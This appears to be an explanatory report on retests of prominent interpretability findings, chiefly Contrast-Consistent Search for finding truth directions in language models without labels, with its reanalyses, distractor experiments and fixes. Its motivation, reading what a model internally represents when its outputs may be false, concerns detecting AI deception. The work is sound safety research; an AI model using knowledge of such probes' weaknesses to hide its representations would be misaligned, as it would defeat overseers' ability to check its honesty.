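# Replications and reanalyses of prominent interpretability findings

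## What is an interpretability finding, and what does it mean to replicate one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts these weights until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the result as an interpretability gap, in which models can do far more than anyone can explain.

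An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a neural network, for example that a certain pattern of numbers represents whether a sentence is true, or that a certain component retrieves facts. Such claims are easy to get wrong. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) criticize the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and point to convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Researchers have therefore retested several of the best-known findings.

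### Inside a transformer

Most of these findings concern transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each token position, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

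The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Each position also has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

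The two terms in the sum come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 has 12 in each layer, move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies over their information in those proportions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", heads can carry information about the tower to the word "in", where the model has to predict what follows. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLP layers that researchers credit with one behaviour.

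There is no reason to expect each of the 768 numbers to stand for one thing, because rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream also has limited space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has numbers. The neurons are hard to label too, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore usually look for directions. A direction is a vector in the space of possible activations along which some property seems to vary, for example from hostile to friendly. A weighted sum of an activation's numbers measures how far the activation lies along it.

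### Three tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of a model's activations from labelled examples. It computes σ(w·a + b), where a is the activation, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the sum into a probability. For example, a researcher might collect activations from layer 12 while a model processes film reviews, then train a probe on them to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones.

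Unlike probing, activation patching intervenes on the model. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and observes how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" are copied into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer shifts from "Paris" to "Rome". The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. This pair can reveal components that matter for the difference between Rome and Paris, but not those that determine that the answer should be a city, because both runs have that in common.

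Steering is also an intervention, usually made by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. The researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. For instance, adding a direction associated with refusal can make a chatbot turn down requests it would normally answer.

### Five claims that a finding may support

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is related to refusal. They might claim that refusal can be read from the activations, that the model uses this information, that the information is in a particular part of the model, that "refusal" is the right description of it, or that the method is useful for some task. These claims need different evidence, and much of the trouble with interpretability findings starts when evidence for one is treated as evidence for another.

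A probe is enough to show readability. It has to predict refusal on prompts outside its training set and beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or random method on the same test. The baseline matters because a probe with many numbers to work with can fit almost anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recalls a 2019 control experiment by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in which probes reached high accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

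Even a valid probe accuracy of 95% does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, an earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, which could both leave a trace in the activation and lead to refusal by another route. The probe would read the trace accurately even if the trace played no part in the refusal. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe can extract a property and how much the model's performance depends on it. To show use, researchers have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes, as patching and steering do. Strictly, though, steering shows only that adding a vector can control the behaviour, because the vector may shift several concepts at once or change the output through a mechanism the model does not use on its own.

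Testing a claim about where a model implements a behaviour requires comparing components. If patching one component restores the behaviour, that component is sufficient under the test conditions, but others may be too. Removing the component tests whether the behaviour needs it, but the result can mislead because transformers often contain backup components that take over when the main one fails. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions, by restoring a component in a damaged run and damaging it in a clean one. Interventions can still leave much unknown. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

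A researcher can also give a direction the wrong label. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in one dataset may separate formal from informal ones equally well, if the honest answers happen to be the formal ones. More data of the same kind won't settle which label is right; the researcher needs examples of honest answers that are informal or dishonest answers that are formal. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT, a Google language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which texts they saw. A good description should also predict something new, such as how the model will behave when a researcher suppresses the direction, or on which inputs it will fail.

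A correct description of a mechanism may be of no practical use if a plain classifier or a well-chosen prompt does the job better and with fewer resources. Testing usefulness requires a fair comparison with such alternatives on a real task that the researchers did not pick to suit their method. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such comparisons were uncommon and that interpretability tools had not done consistently well in them. Conversely, a probe that detects only a correlate of harmful requests can flag them well for as long as the correlation lasts, even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

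Joshi and colleagues studied how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They used a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from observing that two things go together, through changing one to see what happens to the other, to saying what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They compared the method behind each of 186 claims in 50 papers with the verb that described the result. About half the claims (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supports, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" or a probing result as something "the model encodes". The figure falls to 47% if phrases that may only be conventions are not counted as overstatements. Language models did most of the labelling, and their agreement with one another was moderate, so the exact percentage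 deserves little weight. Joshi and colleagues also warn that it does not measure how many findings are wrong. The study suggests that a reader who knows only a paper's headline will often not know which claim the experiments tested.

### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

Research fields have used "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the original data and code give it again, and replicable if new studies with their own data reach consistent results. The Association for Computing Machinery used the two terms the other way round until August 2020, when it swapped them (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The older usage survives in *Mechanist* (2026), which uses the term "reproduction targets" in an experiment where AI systems received only the claims of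 16 interpretability papers. The experiment is replication by the National Academies' definitions, because the systems had to design their own tests without access to the papers or their code.

In this report, a reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data, which does not always give the same numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated checker repeated an AI agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. It found a circuit that overlapped with the original one, but the circuit's correlation score was 0.72 rather than the reported 0.66, and the mismatch appeared in all three evaluation runs. Even though the new score was higher, the discrepancy points to a problem in how the study measured the circuit.

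A replication tests the claim on new models or new data. In interpretability, it is hard to say what counts as the same finding, because two networks with the same design and training data can end up arranged differently inside. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several possible criteria: a component in another model may do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit in a similar position, connect to similar neighbours or have similar weights. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of the open model family Pythia and nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads emerged at a very regular time, after roughly two billion tokens of training text, but their position in the network varied considerably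 more. A claim that such heads form would replicate here, but a claim that they sit in one particular layer might not.

A reanalysis applies new measures or controls to the original evidence. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result robust if different analyses of the same data give similar answers. A result can reproduce perfectly and still depend on a choice that another analyst would have made differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a robustness test for claims about circuits. The researcher runs every combination of analysis choices that a competent analyst could defend and computes the share that agree on the most common conclusion. The claim passes if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement. With α at 10%, at least 90 of 100 analyses would have to agree. The test has so far been tried on only one model and one task.

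These tests can have results between pass and fail. The National Academies treat replication as a matter of degree and stress that a failure to replicate does not always mean someone made a mistake; it may reveal a condition that nobody knew mattered. This report therefore uses three verdicts. A claim is confirmed when a later test that could have contradicted it supports it in its original form. It is qualified when the evidence supports only a narrower or weaker version, for instance when the claim holds only in some models, or when information can be read from a model but has not been shown to be used by it. It is overturned when a test contradicts it, or when a control shows that the original evidence would have looked much the same if the claim were false. In the second case, the claim may still be true, but the original evidence no longer supports it. The verdicts apply to claims, not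 whole papers, so one paper can receive all three.

Researchers have scrutinized four well-known findings in this way. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones without using human labels, and it was proposed as a way to find out what a model believes. Causal tracing uses activation patching to find where a language model processes a fact, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one weight matrix there so that the model states a different fact. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the claim is that its activations represent the state of the board. Sparse autoencoders are networks that reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many researchers expected those directions to help with practical tasks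 such as detecting harmful requests.

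## Can a model's beliefs be found without labels, and how well did the first method do?

The usual way to look for a truth direction is to have people label statements true or false and train a linear probe to predict the labels. The probe learns any errors in the labels too, so if most people share a misconception, a probe that predicts the labels perfectly will reproduce it. The method also can't train on questions nobody knows the answer to, because they have no labels.

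*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS as a way to find a model's beliefs without labels. The motivating concern was that a model's output can differ from what it represents internally. A model trained to imitate people repeats their mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot spot. Collin Burns gave an example in a companion post about how the paper fits into a broader plan for AI safety. A future language model that learned to predict news articles from their publication dates, including articles about events that have not happened yet, would contain a great deal of knowledge that no human could label. Burns argued that a method without labels treats easy questions and questions that humans cannot answer alike, so its success on the easy ones is some evidence that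 it will work on the others.

In the same post, Burns wrote that the paper does not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone can separate what a model "believes" from what a human would say. The experiments tested whether correct answers can be read from activations without labels.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method takes questions with two possible answers and adds each answer to the question to make a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but the researcher does not need to label which. The researcher runs both through the language model and records the activation at the last token, a⁺ for the Yes text and a⁻ for the No text.

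These two activations differ for a dull reason as well as an interesting one, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the dull difference, Burns and colleagues average all the a⁺ vectors in the dataset, average all the a⁻ vectors separately, and subtract each average from its own group. Both groups then centre on zero. (They also rescale the vectors, which matters less.)

Next comes a linear probe, p(a) = σ(w·a + b), whose output stands for the probability that a text is true. Call its outputs for the two texts p⁺ and p⁻. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only w and b, so as to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

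loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could get zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9, which would make both the statement and its negation true, give 1.45. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss.

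The method predicts Yes if the average of its two estimates that the answer is Yes, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this is the same as checking whether w·(a⁺ − a⁻) is positive, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations.

A consistent probe that classifies every true statement as false and every false one as true has exactly the same loss as the correct probe, so training cannot determine which side of the probe means "true". For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses the labels. They also described a way to choose without labels, by using "and" to join two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. The joint statement must be false, so the side it lands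 on is the false side, provided the model can handle conjunctions.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a probe with low loss should have found truth because few other features of a language model would satisfy the same consistency properties. In the companion post, Burns expected even a superhuman model to contain only a few "truth-like" features, such as what is actually true and what a human would say, so a little extra information would be enough to pick the right one. The case for reading CCS as a detector of beliefs depends largely on this expectation.

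### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, common sense and whether one sentence implies another. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot answers, which are the model's own answers adjusted so that each option is chosen half the time. They used a probe trained with labels as an upper bound. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

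| Model | Model's own answers (calibrated) | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of four points depends heavily on T5, where CCS is almost 13 points ahead. Across the other four models, the average gain is just under two points. GPT-J, the only model in the table built like today's chatbots, has the lowest CCS score.

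Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would still work when a model's output is wrong, so they put a list of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looks as if the model output one answer while representing another internally. But the paper also reports that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the strange format may have lowered the model's accuracy without making it imitate falsehoods.

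A probe trained on one dataset also worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests that they had learned more than a quirk of product reviews.

### Roger's reanalysis

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested CCS on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using a modified version of the original code. Roger kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so that a failure of CCS could not be due to missing information, and ran everything with ten random seeds.

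Burns and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested how well it transferred to the others. Roger trained a single CCS probe on all of a model's datasets together and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with one probe per dataset. This confirms the claim that one probe can separate correct from incorrect answers across many tasks, at least for standard test questions that the model can answer.

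Roger then tested untrained probes with random weights, a baseline that the original paper lacked. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The rule for fixing the sign partly explains why this is above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-no task. If a random direction gets 30% of the answers right, the evaluation flips it and counts it as 70%. Random directions may therefore average 50% before the flip and well above 50% after it.

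The flip alone would not bring the score close to 75%. If a probe's answers to 400 test questions were coin tosses, taking the better sign would raise the expected score only from 50% to about 52%. The rest of the improvement over chance must come from the activations. When true and false answers differ strongly along many of the vector's dimensions, nearly any direction picks up some of the difference, with one sign or the other.

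In the comments on the post, Burns agreed with most of it and accepted that later work should use the random baseline. But Burns disputed Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

Fry and colleagues' results, from three models and five datasets, partly support Burns. Random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, CCS 71.1%, and probes trained with labels 86.7%. But the margin between CCS and random probes varied widely. CCS beat random probes by 20 points on activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer. On GPT-Neo, a relative of GPT-J, CCS scored 55.1% and random probes 56.0%.

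Roger next tested whether the direction found by CCS is special by training 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and the twentieth probe was only slightly worse. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that choosing the one that matches a model's beliefs may take much more than the small amount of extra information Burns had hoped would be enough.

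Burns's alternative explanation was that many planes will separate true and false answers if they form two well-separated clusters in a space of a thousand dimensions. In a simple case from the discussion, every true point is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then classifies the points perfectly on its own, and all the coordinates are orthogonal, but there is only one feature. Burns cared about whether the 20 probes are "functionally equivalent", meaning that they give the same answers.

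Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate on the same yes-no questions can disagree on at most 17% of them, so their answers on the test questions must mostly match. This does not settle the dispute, because the questions that matter for Burns's purpose are those where the truth differs from the common human answer, and ordinary test sets contain few of them.

Roger also found that subtracting one direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature. Another commenter reproduced the effect on artificial data with two independent predictive dimensions, so it probably reflects linear algebra more than anything specific to language models.

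A further test concerned the loss itself. If CCS finds something that behaves like truth, its outputs on new questions should be consistent and confident. The natural comparison is a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same number p. Its loss is

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. (The footnote in Roger's post misprints 2p as 2p².) On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, worse than this blind guess. They had overfitted, and often rated the Yes and No texts as both true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the prediction depends only on which of the two scores higher. The original paper's histogram of neatly separated probabilities came from training data, which Burns acknowledged and promised to state in the paper.

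Burns did not think the gap between training and test mattered much, because CCS needs no labels and one can always add the superhuman questions to the training set. But a probe that overfits will have a low loss on whatever it trains on, so a low loss on those questions would be weak evidence that its answers are right. The probe's probabilities are also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. On one question-answering dataset, Fry and colleagues found that CCS outputs from UnifiedQA's encoder, the half that reads the question, looked confident but were only 52.3% accurate, while outputs from the decoder stayed close to 0.5 but were 97.8% accurate.

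Finally, Roger added short suffixes to the texts. They made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, adding a full stop did not hurt accuracy, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sharply lowered the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, where the original paper had applied it. Probes trained with labels were unaffected, so the information was still there. The suffixes affected CCS less eight layers earlier, perhaps because the last layer of a model like GPT-J mostly holds information for predicting the next token.

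### The contrast pairs do most of the work

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss, and most of the early interest went to the loss because it seemed to turn a logical property of truth into a search method. Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method on the same pairs, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the differences a⁺ − a⁻, PCA scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in 2023, calculating from slightly different figures that PCA and a related clustering method recover 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of the performance. Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own runs, in which PCA averaged 73.1% and scored higher than CCS.

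The similarity is no coincidence. Let X and Y be the weighted sums w·a⁺ and w·a⁻, which both average zero after normalisation. PCA looks for the w of fixed length that maximises

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds the most when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency.

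Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained on the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy. Probes trained on the consistency term alone reached 60% to 70%, about what one would expect from Roger's random baseline. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these in well-made contrast pairs. The full loss still helped when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the final full stop instead of the answer word. PCA then fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS stayed above 90%.

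The use of pairs tacitly assumes that Yes and No are correct about equally often. While trying to replicate the original paper, Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that all its datasets had equal numbers of Yes and No answers. If the right answer is always Yes, the average Yes activation contains "true" as well as "Yes", and normalisation subtracts both. In their tests on film reviews, accuracy dropped considerably once the split reached about 20 to 80. The answer to a safety question such as "Is this plan catastrophic?" should be No nearly every time, and balancing such a dataset requires the labels that CCS was supposed to make unnecessary.

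Results on newer models are just as uneven. Schouten and Bloem report 99% to 100% accuracy on simple facts about cities, number comparisons and translations, but 59% and 54% on two reasoning datasets. On some of the other datasets, results varied widely between random seeds. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), only 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% accuracy on generic questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used CCS as a baseline, choosing the best layer as well as the better sign. CCS scored 67% on school mathematics, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 53% on the chat dataset Alpaca. A newer method without labels scored 77%, 90.9% and 68% on the same three tests.

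### Tests on negated sentences

Most of the original contrast pairs were long prompts ending in one of two answers. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested LLaMA 30b on plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These pairs are closer to how people usually explain the idea.

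They first checked probes trained with labels, following a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. After training on other topics, these probes classified statements about scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in sentences without a "not".

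CCS did no better. Its probes reached a very low loss (0.003 to 0.013 in the reported runs) but only 50% to 57% accuracy, and the sign rule makes 50% the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers, the probes were detecting negation: their average output was about 0.97 or higher for ordinary sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. A probe that detects the word "not" has a low loss because it is perfectly consistent and confident, but it carries no information about truth.

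Those figures come from probes with an extra nonlinear layer, which can separate the two groups despite the normalisation. A linear probe cannot separate them this way, because both groups average zero in every direction. Yet Levinstein and Herrmann report in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, that linear probes also reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, with 53% to 56% accuracy. Overfitting may partly explain this. An activation in LLaMA 30b has more than 6,000 numbers, far more than the number of sentence pairs, so a linear probe can reach a low loss with almost any assignment of answers.

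These results are hard to reconcile with Schouten and Bloem's near-perfect scores on simple facts. The two studies used different models and wordings, and Levinstein and Herrmann read only the last few layers, while Schouten and Bloem read a middle one. CCS might therefore have worked on LLaMA 30b with a better choice of wording or layer. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation could exist, but they object to the principle behind CCS because "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test as well as "true" does. A later proof extends this objection to arbitrary features.

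## What do label-free searches find when truth is not the most prominent feature?

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved that every yes/no property of the questions passes the consistency test, including Levinstein and Herrmann's example, "true and commonly believed". They then tested which of these properties CCS finds in practice.

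### Any yes/no feature can have zero loss

A probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any property h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Suppose the probe outputs h on the Yes text and 1 − h on the No text. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer to the question, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), then equals h.

Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive or negative, and a researcher adds the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of texts. Let h be 1 for Shed and 0 for Banana:

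| Answer in the text | Last word | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Shed | 1 |
| negative | Shed | 0 |
| positive | Banana | 0 |
| negative | Banana | 1 |

Every pair gets one 1 and one 0, so the loss is zero, but the probe sorts the questions by their last word without using the reviews. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 reviews, and each has a probe with zero loss, although only one labelling is correct.

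A second theorem covers real probes, which output values between 0 and 1. Given any trained probe and any labelling, we can build a new probe that outputs 1 − p instead of p wherever the trained probe disagrees with the labelling. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which miss a total of 1 by the same amount. The original confidence term would change, because it only checks for outputs near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also checks for outputs near 1. With this version, the new probe has the same loss as the trained one and produces the chosen labelling.

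The theorems prove only that such probes exist as functions, not that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations or that training would find one. The feature CCS finds therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. It may still be truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect that.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

The experiments used three of the original datasets and three models: T5, an instruction-trained version of T5, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar's team also tested PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences a⁺ − a⁻ into two clusters.

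On ordinary film reviews, PCA, k-means and CCS all did well with Chinchilla. After the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" to the reviews, accuracy at classifying them fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word instead. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, split into groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

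The effect was weaker in the instruction-trained model and on a topic classification dataset, where PCA and k-means still found the right answers. The set-up also strengthens the distraction, because the added word comes last and the methods read the activation at the last token.

The next experiment used a more natural distraction, someone's opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said at random that "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative". It ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5, while the instruction-trained model needed several. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this by checking whether Alice's answer and the final answer are the same word. The result shows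 that the methods missed the sentiment, but it is weak evidence that they found a representation of what Alice believes.

Another version left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The methods then had to classify a new text, which was about a company in half the tests. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of the probe meant "true", so that systematic errors about companies would be visible. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate.

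Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not replicate this result on three smaller models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe tracked Alice's answers, and PCA classified every company text correctly. The model's own answers did follow Alice's, and their accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. These were not strictly mistakes, since the prompt asked what Alice would say. But the result is close to what Burns and colleagues had hoped for, because the correct answer could be read from the activations without labels even though the output was false. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference. The instruction-trained T5 had also remained accurate in the original experiment, so the evidence that CCS picks up an implied opinion comes only from Chinchilla.

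The last of these experiments used questions that invite common misconceptions. Instead of adding a distraction, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to read each question literally and avoid common myths. This raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means. They argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such wording.

Results from Laurito and colleagues on another dataset of true and false claims suggest that the instruction makes the information easier to find but doesn't change what the model works out. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without the instruction, so the information was equally available in both cases, but PCA's score rose from 66% to 79% when the instruction was added.

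### How can a linear probe learn "banana"?

The banana result puzzled some readers. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detects only "Shed" gives them the same output, and the loss is high. To get a low loss, the probe's output has to depend on both the word and the answer, as in the table above. The output is 1 when either the text ends in "Shed" or its answer is "negative", but not both (an exclusive-or).

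A linear probe cannot normally compute an exclusive-or. If the activations had one direction for the answer and another for the added word, the four kinds of text would sit at the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Normalisation also removes the direction for the answer.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied in an online discussion that the model has a third direction, for the exclusive-or. Let s be a text's position along this direction, with s = +1 for the two rows of the table where the output is 1 and s = −1 for the others. Half the "positive" texts have s = +1 and half have s = −1, so their average is zero and normalisation does not change s. The two texts in each pair have opposite values of s, as the CCS loss requires. The difference between them is +2 for Shed and −2 for Banana, so PCA and k-means can also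 find this direction.

Truth has the same exclusive-or structure here, because a completed text is false when exactly one of the review and the answer is positive. A procedure that removed every exclusive-or would therefore remove truth as well, so more normalisation is not an easy fix. However, working out whether an answer fits a review is obviously useful for a language model, while combining "Shed" with "negative" has no obvious use.

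Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found Shah's claim implausible and ran experiments to disprove it, but the results supported it. In the resulting post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks pointed out that the number of possible exclusive-ors grows exponentially with the number of basic features. Twenty features allow about a million, and a model is unlikely to need them all.

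One explanation is that the combinations are useful, because with directions for two properties and their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any yes/no function of the two with a weighted sum. The other is that they are a by-product of other computations. Either way, the finding undermines Burns's expectation that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, because any prominent yes/no property of the questions could add another.

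### Removing the distraction, or ranking the directions

A researcher who knew which texts ended in "Shed" could solve the problem by normalising them separately. All "positive" texts in that group have s = +1, so subtracting their average removes s. Laurito and colleagues form such groups without knowing the distraction by averaging the two activations in each pair and clustering the averages. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so truth should largely cancel out, but the added word is the same in both and remains. They then normalise the Yes and No texts separately within each cluster.

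On film reviews with Mistral-7B, this gave the following accuracies:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy for CCS but did not change the effect of prompt wording. It probably needs a fairly even mix of right and wrong answers within each cluster, just as ordinary CCS needs one across the whole dataset.

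Schouten and Bloem tried to find all the competing directions. They first checked whether the confidence term matters only because it stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. They blocked that solution by fixing the length of w and removing directions in which the data did not vary, but the consistency term alone still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy. The confidence term apparently helps by pulling the probe towards directions of high variance. This helps explain the banana result, since a prominent distraction creates a high-variance direction.

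High variance does matter for a good reason. Along a direction where activations barely vary, the scores of both texts are close to zero, so they look consistent whatever the direction means. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be judged relative to variance. Writing X and Y again for the weighted sums w·a⁺ and w·a⁻, the simpler version of their method looks for the w of length 1 that minimises

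E[XY]

This method keeps the part of the PCA formula that measures contrast and drops the two terms that reward variance on its own. It solves an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and does not depend on a random seed. The result is a list of directions ranked by their eigenvalues, which measure how strong the contrast is.

The list of directions helped explain why CCS had done badly on COPA, a dataset that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. One item begins "A man cut in front of me in the long line", and the possible answers are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The next one predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Nobody had added this distracting feature to COPA, so the problem that Farquhar and colleagues created artificially also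 occurs in ordinary data.

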